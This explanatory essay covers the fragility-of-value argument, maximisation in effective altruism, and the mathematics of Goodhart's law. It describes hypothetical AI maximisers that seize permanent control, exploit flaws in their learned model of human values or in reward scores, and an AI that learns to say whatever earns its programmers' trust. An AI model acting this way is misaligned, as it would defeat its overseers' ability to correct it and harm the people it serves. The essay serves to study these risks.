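# The fragility of value and the risks of maximisation in effective altruism

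## What do fragile value and maximising mean?

Value fragility is the claim that if a powerful agent pursues a slightly wrong version of what is valuable, and pursues it hard enough, the result will be worth very little by the right version. The idea comes from work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, and its best-known statement is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Effective altruism is a movement and field of research whose members try to do as much good as they can with the money and time they give. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the movement, argued in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) that this aim carries a related danger, because effective altruists propose to maximise something that none of them can define precisely.

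Both arguments rest on a gap between what an agent pursues and what matters. They leave open whether value is fragile, whether any person or machine will optimise hard enough for that to matter, and what to do if so. Someone can accept that value is fragile but deny that anyone or anything will optimise that hard, and several writers in this debate hold roughly this view.

### A choice with numbers

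Suppose a health official has one budget and two ways to spend it. Programme A will certainly save 100 lives. Programme B has a 60% chance of saving 200 lives and a 40% chance of saving nobody. To compare them the official needs a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better. The plainest rule is to count the lives. The expected value of a programme is then the average of its possible scores, each weighted by its probability:

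- Programme A: 1 × 100 = 100
- Programme B: (0.6 × 200) + (0.4 × 0) = 120

A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score on its objective. So a maximiser of lives saved picks B. (Lives saved are its maximand, the thing it maximises.)

The answer depends on the utility function as much as on the odds. A second official might think the first hundred lives matter more than the second hundred, and score each outcome by the square root of the number saved. Programme A then scores 10 and B scores 0.6 × 14.1, or about 8.5, so this official picks A. Both officials calculated correctly, but a slight difference in what they want reversed the decision.

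A maximiser also chooses the option with the highest expected value, however small the difference. If B's chance of success falls to 51%, its expected value is 102, and the official who counts lives still chooses it, accepting a 49% chance of saving nobody in order to save two more lives on average. A maximiser ignores anything outside its utility function. If the official had promised programme A to the hundred people who need it, the promise would matter only to the extent that breaking it led to deaths later.

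Many people are reluctant to maximise expected value when success is very unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 200 million lives has an expected value of 200 lives, which is higher than that of either programme. In *Effective Altruism*, William MacAskill (2017), an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, lists as an open question whether to maximise expected value when the chances are small and the stakes huge, or to follow some other decision theory.

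The same arithmetic, run in reverse, gives a meaning to statements such as "this future would lose most of its value". Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill use it this way in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run future. On their definition, a near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and imminent extinction is better than the other future for certain. So if a future is worth only 1% as much as the best one, it would be right to give it up for a 2% chance of the best and a 98% chance of extinction. On this scale, a claim of near-total loss is a severe judgement on any future with people in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable moral views do not allow such comparisons.

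### Why agents pursue proxies

The example specified the official's aim, but in practice agents mostly optimise a proxy, a stand-in for what they want that can be measured or written down. A school that wants its pupils to learn might track their exam marks. A charity that wants to improve lives might count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a unit in which a year of full health counts as one and a year of illness as some fraction of one. In his notes on effective altruism, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2022) records a common complaint that effective altruists tend to undervalue science, social justice and creativity because these are much harder to measure than QALYs.

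People use proxies partly because the target is hard to measure, and sometimes because there is no agreed target. Karnofsky thinks the latter is true of "the good" itself, because effective altruists are conceptually confused about it, cannot reliably define it and disagree about it a great deal. An organisation without an agreed target still has to decide how to spend its money, so it adopts a working substitute.

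The problem is more obvious with a machine, because somebody has to put the objective into code or training data. In *Complexity of value*, a reference page from 2016, Yudkowsky imagines a programmer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When corrected, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person inside a perfect simulation. The programmer now has to explain that friendships should be real, and then what makes a friendship good. Each answer adds something that did not follow from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky calls this a very bad example that may still give the right intuition, which seems fair, because the story is not evidence about how any actual AI learns. But it does show how many plausible ways there are to misinterpret one ordinary phrase.

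Proxies are often good enough, but they tend to stop tracking their targets once somebody optimises them. This tendency is called Goodhart's law. For example, exam marks track learning until teachers begin to teach to the exam.

### Complexity is one claim and fragility another

"Value isn't just complicated, it's fragile," Yudkowsky wrote in 2009. There are two claims in that sentence, and people often run them together.

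Complexity of value is the claim that nobody can compress human values into a short, simple rule. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. Yudkowsky first supports the claim with a list by the philosopher William Frankena of what people seem to value for its own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. He argues that the list can't be reduced to a single item such as happiness, even if the others all make people happy, because an agent that cared only about happiness would provide the others only if it had few options. If it could make only small changes to the world, it might well give people a little more freedom, since that would make them a little happier. A very powerful agent would look for the most efficient way to produce happiness, and would probably end up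 with a great many brains set to maximum happiness and no freedom anywhere.

Yudkowsky adds a counting argument. There are far fewer short strings than long ones, so most long strings have no short description. He puts the chance that a 1,000-byte string has a 990-byte description below one in 1,024. That bound is very loose, since ten bytes are 80 bits and the true fraction is nearer one in 10²⁴. The argument gives some reason to distrust any one-line theory of value, but it concerns strings picked at random, and human values came out of evolution and culture, which are not random in that way. Yudkowsky grants that no general proof rules out every simple theory, and that a fairly short program might pin down human values by rerunning evolution repeatedly until something like humanity appeared. He sets that case aside because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing and would create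 and discard whole species of thinking beings.

Fragility concerns how much value a mistake would destroy. Yudkowsky claims that deleting 50 bytes from an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness may lose all of the value rather than 5% of it, for instance if the missing bytes required that somebody conscious be there to have the experience. His reference page lists fragility as one of three propositions that make up the larger complexity thesis, which has probably made it harder for readers to distinguish the two.

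Values could be complex without being fragile. Suppose there are 1,000 separate goods, each of which takes a page to describe and can contribute at most a thousandth of all possible value. The shortest full description is then 1,000 pages long. A maximiser given only 950 of those pages and plenty of resources would supply those 950 goods to the full, neglect the other 50, and produce a world with about 95% of the possible value. This result depends on the goods adding up independently, with none of the missing ones needed for the rest. *On the fragility of values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a related case in which an agent maximises the right utility function plus a foreign one. Under an assumption about how the two are scaled, the world it makes is still a good one. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out in full, and that the fragility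 lies in the first attempt to define them.

Values could also be simple and fragile. If the worth of a future were the product of ten scores between 0 and 1, the rule would fit on one line. Yet a future with nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0 would be worth nothing, even though its average score is 0.81. Forethought's essay treats the value of the future in roughly this way, as a product of many factors. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) gives a different kind of example. Classical utilitarians have a simple goal, the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain. Carlsmith asks what would stop them from splitting into factions with slightly different ideas of optimal pleasure, "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2". If either faction controlled the universe, it would fill it with something the other might regard as close to worthless.

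The length of Frankena's list is evidence that values are complex, but very little evidence that they are fragile. The effect of omitting an item depends on how the items combine and on how far the agent can optimise. Yudkowsky's pessimism requires values to be both complex and fragile. Writing them down would be a long job if they were only complex, but partial progress would still help, and if they were only fragile the job would be short, though it would leave no room for error.

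### "As much as possible"

MacAskill defines effective altruism as a project in which people use reason and evidence "to figure out how to benefit others as much as possible", and then act on what they find. He describes its aims as welfarist (they concern wellbeing), impartial (everyone's wellbeing counts equally) and maximising. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) collects five earlier definitions and finds the idea of maximising in all of them. The first, Karnofsky's from 2013, includes the phrase "as much good as possible with each dollar and each hour". The November 2026 version of the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit* still uses the phrase "as much as possible".

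A person can do more good by giving more or by achieving more with what they already give, and MacAskill's definition of effective altruism involves maximising only in the second sense. Someone who gives away 10% of their income tries to do the most good with that 10%, and the definition does not apply to the other 90%. The definition also imposes no duty to do good. MacAskill thinks it reasonable to hold that if a person may permissibly do no good with a sum of money, they may also aim to do some good with it, even if less than they could. He also says explicitly that effective altruism does not license violating people's rights for the greater good.

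Effective altruists differ over how much of the maximising idea they accept. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 of them, which MacAskill cites, 56.5% called effective altruism a moral duty or obligation and 37.7% called it an opportunity. Two years earlier, when "both" was also an option, 42% chose it, 34% chose "opportunity" and only 21% chose "obligation". The respondents were volunteers, and the question's wording evidently affected the answers a lot, so these figures show that members disagree but are a poor measure of how much.

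Nielsen suggests that effective altruism comes in different strengths, depending on how far a person accepts maximising, and observes that many members back away from it in practice. He quotes the case of Julia Wise from a book by the philosopher Peter Singer. Wise used to ask herself in the supermarket whether she needed ice cream as much as a poor woman elsewhere needed a vaccine for her child, which made shopping maddening. She and her husband decided instead on a sum to give away over the next six months and treated the rest as their own to spend. The Centre for Effective Altruism, where Wise now works, prescribes no amount of giving, and notes in its press kit that many adherents care about rights, freedom, inequality and personal virtue for their own sake. Few of these people are maximisers in the strict sense.

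### How the two worries met

Yudkowsky published his essay on 29 January 2009 with superhuman AI in mind. The usual illustration of its argument is the paperclip maximiser, a machine that takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips. Karnofsky's essay, published on 2 September 2022, is about people and a movement, though he remarks in passing that his point "vaguely echoes some concerns about AI alignment". *The Happiness Maximizer*, an entry in a contest that year for criticism of effective altruism, made a similar comparison. In January 2024 Carlsmith applied the argument about AI to humans, asking whether people with slightly different values should fear one another's ideal futures as Yudkowsky fears the paperclips. In August 2025 Moorhouse and MacAskill brought fragility into effective altruism's own thinking about the long run. MacAskill, who had led the drafting of the phrase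 "as much as possible", was now arguing that humanity could easily miss most of what is possible. That November, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepted for the sake of argument that an AI which optimised extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world of almost no value to humans, but he denied that anyone needs to build such an AI.

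## Why would losing one part of human value lose nearly all of it?

*Value is Fragile* argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it come, reliably and in detail, from human morals and "metamorals" (roughly, the standards people use when they revise their morals). Yudkowsky begins with the objection that this is parochial, since a galaxy of agents quite unlike humans could find great value in goals of their own. He thinks a good future would indeed contain strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and enjoy things no human could follow. But he doesn't think this happens by default. Somebody has to want a varied and surprising universe and work to bring it about, and he thinks only some humans do.

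The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Humans care about many separate things, and a future needs several of them to be worth anything at all.
2. These cares come from the particular history of human evolution, so another kind of mind need not share them.
3. A powerful agent produces what its goals favour and spends nothing on anything else, unless that helps it reach its goals.
4. So if its goals omit one of the necessary things, the future will lack that thing.
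5. Once such an agent is in charge, nobody who wants the missing thing has the power to restore it.

Most of the support for these steps is outside the essay. Yudkowsky writes that a full defence would require going back over three quarters of his posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he then wrote, and that for now he will just state the conclusion. But he does describe three imaginary minds to support the first step.

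### Three minds with one thing missing

A mind with nearly all human values except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, would find the best experience it could and replay it forever, everywhere it could reach. The experience may be superb, and anyone might be glad to have it once. Boredom is also hard to specify. In *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same month, Yudkowsky notes that people don't tire of living under the same laws of physics every day, but they would tire of playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever. Slightly changing the colour of the pixels each time would not help. So a programmer who remembered to include boredom would still have to specify which repetitions count.

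Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real. It gives itself the feeling of having made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without doing any of them. It even feels that its experiences are new when they aren't.

Yudkowsky then considers the reverse case, an agent that has every human value except valuing subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. He admits he doesn't quite know whether this is possible, because consciousness still confuses him to some extent.

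These examples are not equally convincing. The unconscious discoverer is a strong case because, on almost any view that makes wellbeing central, a universe where nobody can feel anything is worth nothing. How convincing the other two are depends on what the reader already values. A classical utilitarian might see no loss in endlessly repeated bliss or in blissful delusion. This disagreement raises a separate problem for the argument.

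Yudkowsky also limits the claim. "Not every single blow will shatter all value," he writes, though more than one possible blow would. He doesn't say how many, and the risk depends heavily on the number. Suppose human values had 100 parts, of which exactly three were essential. Leaving out one part at random would carry a 3% chance of losing everything. Leaving out ten would raise the chance to about 27%, and otherwise only the value of those ten parts would be lost. The thought experiments give reason to believe that some parts are essential, but they don't show how likely a given mistake is to hit one.

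### Why another mind would not supply the missing part

Yudkowsky argues that a mind, however clever, would not necessarily arrive at the missing values by itself, because human values came from a particular evolutionary history. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more surviving offspring, but it gave animals hunger, lust, curiosity, affection and many other separate drives that happened to help their ancestors reproduce, rather than a single desire to maximise offspring. People now follow these drives for their own sake, even when no offspring will result, as anyone who uses contraception does. Yudkowsky tells this history in the essay *Thou Art Godshatter* to explain why nobody should expect human values to be simple. The history also implies that human values are partly an accident, and that a mind with a different history could have quite different drives, or only one.

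An intelligent agent needs to try new things to find better options, but it doesn't need to get bored the way humans do. Suppose someone will eat out a thousand times in a city with 50 restaurants and wants only the best possible food. They should try many restaurants early on, when they can still return to a good find hundreds of times, and then go to the best one for the rest of their life. Most people would be sick of it within a month. Yudkowsky expects the vast majority of possible maximisers to behave like this diner, exploring only while it is worthwhile and then repeating the best thing they have found.

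*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, makes a similar case about curiosity. An agent can estimate how useful a piece of information would be and look for it only when it's worth the effort. In one example, a person digs up an odd-looking patch of dirt out of curiosity and finds buried treasure. An agent without curiosity could still dig there, without enjoying the search, if investigating odd things had proved useful often enough in the past.

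In a LessWrong discussion of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a paper Yudkowsky presented in 2011, one reader objected that efficient optimisers do show boredom while most possibilities remain unexplored. In a large universe, this boredom could last a very long time. But an optimiser stops exploring when exploring is no longer useful, even though humans would still want novelty.

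The last step in the argument is that nothing would repair the loss. A superintelligence might well notice that it was replaying one moment forever, but it would not count this as a mistake because it would lack the standard by which repetition is bad. Humans have that standard, but if they are dead or powerless there is, in Yudkowsky's words, "nothing left to want to bring it back".

This assumes that one agent has taken permanent control. Yudkowsky expected something like this. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from December 2008, he describes an AI built by people with shallow insight, which improves itself haphazardly and may change its own values as it does so. Once it is clever enough to improve itself with guarantees, its values stay fixed forever.

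### A wish that goes wrong

Yudkowsky's best worked example, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), involves a time machine rather than an AI. Someone in a wheelchair is outside a burning building in which their elderly mother is trapped. They own an Outcome Pump, a small device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. It can't take instructions in English, so the owner gives it a photograph of the mother and a rule that makes a reset less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre. The pump also has a regret button and avoids futures in which the owner presses it, but a burning beam kills the owner before they can.

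The pump changes the odds of different outcomes. If it resets 99% of the futures in which a fair coin lands heads and 1% of those in which it lands tails, the coin will come up tails 99 times out of 100. The same arithmetic explains the explosion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the pump a firefighter has a one in ten chance of carrying the mother 20 metres from the centre, and an explosion has a one in a million chance of throwing her 100 metres.

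- If each extra 10 metres makes a future twice as likely to escape a reset, the explosion gains a factor of 2⁸, or 256. The firefighter is still about 390 times more likely.
- If each extra 10 metres makes it ten times as likely, the explosion gains a factor of 100 million. It is now 1,000 times more likely than the firefighter.

Both rules rank the outcomes in the same order. They differ only in how hard the pump searches.

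If the owner forbids explosions, the mother might instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each new rule excludes one bad outcome but leaves others possible. The owner wants her alive, unburned, not traumatised, and still in touch with her family and friends. They would accept the death of the family dog if necessary, but would rather avoid it. They wouldn't trade another person's life for hers, but might be unsure about a convicted murderer's. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because nobody can tell in advance which of their values they will need to judge how the device grants a wish.

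People miss the danger because a human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building. Yudkowsky compares this mistake to that of some early biologists, who expected selection for small populations to make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females. The experiment is the only laboratory evidence in this account, and it concerns selection, a process without a mind.

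In a note added to the story in May 2024, Yudkowsky complains that people were misrepresenting it as a claim that a superintelligence would struggle to understand or predict human values. He says the point is how much an AI's goals have to contain, whatever the AI knows. The conclusion also depends on how strong the search is, since a crude wish was fairly safe under the first set of odds above. Yudkowsky allows for this by including a genie that isn't very powerful or intelligent among the kinds he lists.

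### How fast does value fall away?

Yudkowsky presented the general thesis to an academic audience in a short conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). In his original 2009 essay, he wrote that some omissions are fatal. He goes further in his 1,000-byte example on the later reference page on complexity of value, where he says that the value of the result "falls off rapidly" if someone starts to mutate an exact definition of worthwhile happiness. He argues that if human values are also complex, there may be no simple hand-coded goal that secures even 20% of the possible value.

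His only support for the rapid fall is that one example, and the bytes that require a conscious observer are about the worst 50 anyone could lose. It is harder to say what a typical loss would do, partly because bytes are an odd unit for measuring lost value. The damage from deleting 50 bytes can depend on how the information is stored, which has nothing to do with human values. Deleting them from the middle of a computer program will often stop it from running, while a file with enough redundancy survives the same loss intact.

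*On the fragility of values* contains a simple model in which leaving out one part of value does lose all of it. Each of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, gets a score, and the value of a world is the lowest of these scores. If a maximiser's definition of value includes every component except autonomy, it has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so the world it produces has zero value by the full definition.

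But taking the minimum is a severe way to combine values. A commenter on the post observed that an AI following this rule might refuse a change that reduced one component by 0.001% even if it improved all the others a thousandfold, and few people would make that choice. Human values probably fall between a minimum and a sum, with a few parts that everything else depends on and many that matter only in proportion to their size.

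### Faces and nostrils

In all of these examples, somebody writes a description of what is good and leaves something out entirely. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, doubted that realistic errors would look like that. Someone who tried to define a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but a machine-learning system trained on a great many faces produces faces that have nostrils, though they may be slightly off. Grace expects that an AI that learned what human flourishing looks like from examples would make similarly mild errors and destroy much less value. She also thinks the usual illustrations underrate written definitions, because they come from one writer who spends an hour imagining how somebody more ignorant could fail. A hundred people who spent a hundred years on a detailed description might come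 quite close.

Image generators have since become very good at faces, so that half of the comparison has held up. The other half is weaker, because a face generator is built to produce typical faces, while a maximiser would look for whichever image its model of a face scored highest, even if the model was wrong about that image. An early reply to Grace raised this worry about morality, predicting that a maximiser would find and exploit "bugs" in its model of what people value. Experiments on image networks give the worry some support. When researchers searched directly for the picture that most strongly activates part of a network, they often got noise and strange high-frequency patterns instead of a recognisable object. The mathematics of proxies deals with when this happens and how bad it gets.

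Yudkowsky had another reason to doubt that good behaviour learned from examples would carry over to new situations. He argues on the reference page that learning facts has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that match the evidence. Because of that core, abilities that evolved for finding fruit trees and recognising dangerous snakes eventually allowed people to work out general relativity. If value has no such core, an AI that does well on three kinds of moral problem may fail on a fourth that is unlike anything in its training. He would be suspicious even if it succeeded, since an AI that had learned to say whatever earns its programmers' trust would look the same. This is a fair reason for caution about cases far from the training examples, but it depends on values being complex, so it can't also be evidence that they are. Language models have since provided much more direct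 evidence than faces on whether machines can learn human values.

Grace also argues that the worst outcomes require an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI gains influence gradually and people can keep modifying it, the outcome depends on how fast they correct it compared with how fast its influence grows. She points out that the world already contains many agents whose aims differ from broad human values, including corporations and some strange individuals, and that laws and social pressures restrain them. She calls this "already pretty alarming", but is not sure that imperfect AI would be worse. Even if some errors became permanent, she thinks the result might be a wondrous utopia that falls short of the best one.

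But today's corrections work partly because no company or government is stronger than all the others together. An AI that slowly became that strong might be as hard to correct as one that did so overnight. Grace considers the whole question an empirical one about the size of different effects, and in 2019 she hadn't seen much analysis of it.

### Fragile to what, and measured how?

In January 2021 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued that Grace and the people who replied to her were often debating different propositions. Fragility, he wrote, measures how much the value of the outcome changes when something earlier changes a little, so it is undefined until someone specifies what changes and what process follows. A small error in a utility function may ruin everything if the agent is an all-powerful maximiser, but may do little harm if the agent optimises mildly or is one system among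 many in a society that can correct it. Turner gives the example of social media recommender systems, which he thinks would have taken less control from people if society had already learned to manage the effects of machine learning.

Much of the disagreement about whether value is fragile comes from different expectations about how AI will develop. Someone who expects a maximiser to take over suddenly will call value fragile, and someone who expects a slow transition with many AI systems will say it isn't, even if they agree completely about human values.

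John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, wanted to keep the question about values separate from predictions about AI. He argued that calling a goal "slightly wrong" presupposes some measure of distance, and that nobody knows which measure is relevant. Two worlds that look almost identical to an AI may be disastrously different to a person. He would therefore ask which measures of distance make value fragile, and then work out which measure applies to a given scenario. If one AI takes over quickly, the relevant measure is probably how similar outcomes look to that AI. If competing companies run the world through AI, outcomes with similar profits might count as close, even if a river is clean in one and poisoned in the other. Yudkowsky's bytes are also a measure of distance, and so, more loosely, is Grace's "very facelike".

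One reply to Wentworth was that machine learning seems good at learning such measures. Neural networks can recognise speech, for example, even though nobody can write a simple rule for doing so. Wentworth answered that a network can predict things well without sharing human concepts, and that people can't check whether it has learned the right measure of value if they can't state that measure themselves. He compared the problem to designing the world's largest bridge, which an engineer would not build just because ordinary designs had stood up so far. This is a good argument for checking, but it is not evidence that the network has got human values wrong, since a bridge that nobody has checked may still stand.

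Wentworth also sketched a toy model of what a precise answer might look like. In it, all possible worlds form a landscape in which height is value and the best world is at a summit. The ground drops steeply from the summit in some directions and hardly at all in others. Near the summit, a small move *d* in one direction lowers value by about ½*kd*², where *k* measures how sharply the ground curves in that direction. If the summit is worth 100, a move of 1 in a steep direction with *k* = 100 lowers value by 50. The same move in a flat direction with *k* = 0.02 lowers it by 0.01, which is 5,000 times less.

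How much damage a slightly wrong goal does depends on which features of the world a maximiser can change. If it can change only features that have little effect on value, the outcome will still be nearly as good as the best possible one. If it can also change features that have a large effect, the outcome may be much worse. The presence of conscious experience presumably has a large effect on value, and the exact number of symphonies a fairly small one.

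The number of directions matters too. A move of 0.1 in one steep direction lowers value by only 0.5, but moves of 0.1 in a hundred such directions lower it by 50. Complex values could therefore be fragile even if each error were small. This is a problem for Grace's argument, because she expects machine learning to make small errors in many places. Wentworth says the model has a very long list of problems. One is that it describes value only near its maximum, whereas the usual worry about extreme optimisation is that it leads far away, to outcomes unlike any that people used to check the goal.

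### From "not optimised" to "worthless"

Turner defends a weaker version of Yudkowsky's thesis that holds whatever the landscape looks like. No course of action can serve every possible goal at once, so we shouldn't expect a future optimised for what humans value unless something steers towards it. Humanity itself could do the steering, or people using AI systems as tools, so an AI with human values isn't required. This claim is hard to deny, but it is modest, because things can be worth a great deal to people without being optimised for human values, as the Amazon rainforest is.

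Turner suggests a premise about resources to get from there to "almost nothing of worth". Even a world that is only tolerable by human standards takes matter and energy that an agent with other goals could use for something else, and for most goals the best outcome leaves none of it for people. The premise holds for a paperclip maximiser. Sparing the Earth would reduce the number of paperclips it could make from everything within reach, though only by a minute fraction.

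The premise is less certain for other agents. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* noted that the modern world produces lots of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it, so something may be plentiful as a by-product. The post's author replied that most things aren't like that, and that the modern world mass-produces only a few of the molecules possible in nature. This seems right for friendship or beauty in a universe run by an agent with no use for either. But an agent that cared about people even slightly, and valued each additional galaxy less than the last, could leave them the Earth with almost no loss to its other goals. And if several agents divided the resources, those that shared human values might have enough to build something worthwhile.

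## When does optimising a slightly wrong objective end badly?

An agent whose goals omit one human good might leave a world worth nothing, or one nearly as good as the best possible. Mathematics can't determine which to expect in reality, but it does identify conditions that lead to each. Most of the relevant work concerns Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy can stop tracking its target:

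- Regressional: choosing a high score also means choosing luck in the score. The tallest person at a basketball trial is probably not the best player.
- Extremal: an extreme score occurs in conditions where the usual relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit is a poor guide to the damage a hurricane will do.
- Causal: acting on the proxy breaks its link with the target. A teacher who alters the marks raises them without teaching anybody anything.
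- Adversarial: other people exploit the proxy. In a story from colonial India that may be a legend, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The argument that value is fragile relies mainly on regressional and extremal effects, which can spoil the result even when nobody cheats.

### Noise in the score

Suppose an employer tests job applicants. Let *V* be an applicant's true ability, measured relative to the average, and let *X* be the error in the test, which has mean zero and is independent of ability. The employer sees only the score, *U* = *V* + *X*. If *V* and *X* both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), what ability should the employer expect of an applicant who scores *u*?

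Let *k* = var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*X*)), where var is variance, a measure of how widely a quantity spreads. Let *R* = *V* − *kU*, which is what remains of ability after subtracting *k* times the score.

1. The covariance of *V* and *U* is var(*V*), because the error is independent of ability.
2. The variance of *U* is var(*V*) + var(*X*).
3. So the covariance of *R* and *U* is var(*V*) − *k*(var(*V*) + var(*X*)), which is zero.
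4. Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the score carries no information about *R*, whose mean is zero.

It follows that E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *ku* = *u* · var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*X*)).

If ability and error both have variance 1, then *k* is one half. The best scorer out of 100 applicants will on average score about 3.5 and have an ability of about 1.8. The best out of a million will on average score about 6.9 and have an ability of about 3.4. Average ability is about half the score in both cases, but the larger pool still tends to produce the better recruit.

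Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to errors that depend on the target. If *c* is the covariance between ability and error, the multiplier becomes (var(*V*) + *c*) / (var(*V*) + var(*X*) + 2*c*). The numerator is the covariance of ability with the score, so if ability and error are jointly normal, a proxy with any positive correlation to its target remains useful however strict the selection. Among the top scorers, the correlation between score and target falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, which is why Majka and El-Mhamdi count this as a form of Goodhart's law. They call it benign because the target keeps rising.

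### When large errors are not rare enough

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Financial returns are a familiar example. Heavy-tailed errors change the most likely explanation of a very high score.

A score of 10 could combine an ability of 5 with an error of 5, or average ability with an error of 10. If ability and error are both normally distributed with variance 1, the first explanation is about 70 billion times as likely, because one huge deviation is far rarer than two large ones. If ability is still normal but large errors of size *x* have a probability density proportional to 1/*x*³, the second is more likely by a factor of about 33,000.

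The effect can appear suddenly. Suppose the test works as before 999 times in 1,000, but in the remaining case a scanner fails and the standard deviation of the error rises from 1 to 10.

| Score | Expected ability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 1.56 |
| 7 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

In a pool of 100 applicants, the top scorer is nearly always somebody good. In a pool of a million, the scanner has failed about 1,000 times and the top score almost certainly comes from one of those failures. (The failed tests still have normal errors in this example, so beyond a score of 10 expected ability creeps up by about a hundredth of a point per point.)

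Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with a truly heavy tail the gain disappears altogether, so that as the employer raises the minimum score, the expected ability of those who pass falls back to the average of all applicants. Their theorem assumes that *V* and *X* are independent, that *V* has a finite mean, and that the tail of *V* is thinner than that of *X* by a sufficient margin. It also assumes that *X* is "subexponential", meaning roughly that when two errors add up to something enormous, one of them alone is responsible. Conversely, they prove that if the error's tail shrinks faster than every exponential and *V* has no upper limit, the expected value of *V* rises without bound as the minimum score rises.

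"Catastrophic" in the paper's title means that optimising is no better than not optimising. How bad that is depends on how good the average option is. An average applicant can probably do the job, but an average arrangement of the atoms in a galaxy presumably contains nothing anyone would value.

The tail of the error also determines how strict a selection can safely be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 to its target. On their approximations, if the error is normal, the score remains informative until the selection is as strict as about one option in 50 billion. If the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed form, selecting fewer than the top 14% may already be counterproductive. Choosing the top 1% safely would then require a correlation of 0.99995. Few real measures of things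 people care about come close to that. However, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) cautions that such results are proved only for particular families of distributions, even if they suggest a wider pattern.

The outcome also depends on whether errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that in real systems they are not. When errors depend on true value, even well-behaved ones can cause trouble. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of ability, but only mediocre applicants have noisy scores. The top scores then go to mediocre applicants who got lucky, and the expected ability of those selected stays below a fixed ceiling however high a score the employer requires.

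*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses a similar case, where somebody generates *n* answers to a problem and keeps the one with the highest score. Correct answers have a higher average score than wrong ones, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. Generating more answers helps at first and then hurts. The turning point is roughly *n* = exp(*d*² / 2*s*²), where *d* is the gap between the average scores and *s* is the difference between the standard deviations. With *s* = 1, the turning point is about seven answers when *d* = 2 and about 3,000 when *d* = 4. A moderately better proxy can therefore be safe under much more optimisation.

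Errors that depend on the true value can also produce outcomes well below average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error with zero mean and the same variance for every option, but with the heaviest tail on the worst options. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the target can't fall below zero and averages 1, and large errors tend to occur where the target is small. Selecting for scores above 20 can then reduce the target's expected value to less than 0.01. In that example a lighter tail makes the expected value fall faster, so heavier tails don't always do more harm.

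The risk also depends on the method of optimisation. Developers who train a language model to earn a high score often add a penalty for departing from its original behaviour, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Kwa and colleagues prove that this gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors in the score. A model could behave almost exactly as before but, once in a million answers, give one that is mistakenly scored at 100 million. This would raise its average score by about 100 for a tiny penalty, without making its answers any better. Generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest score is less vulnerable to these errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the score then grows no faster than roughly a power of log *n*, for a class of errors that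 includes some heavy-tailed ones. This limit doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer is good.

### Searching beyond familiar cases

An employer who knows how often the scanner fails can allow for it, and will hire someone who scored 5 ahead of someone who scored 10. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, treats regressional effects as the easiest kind to beat for this reason. It compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to foresee because the relationship between proxy and target changes sharply outside the observed range.

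Carlsmith reconstructs an informal argument from extremal effects to fragile value. A slightly wrong utility function is correlated with the true one across the limited range of options that people normally compare, but extreme optimisation searches a much larger space, where the correlation breaks down. A high score on the wrong function is then no evidence of true value, so the best guess is that the highest-scoring option is worth as much as a random arrangement of matter and energy, which is almost nothing.

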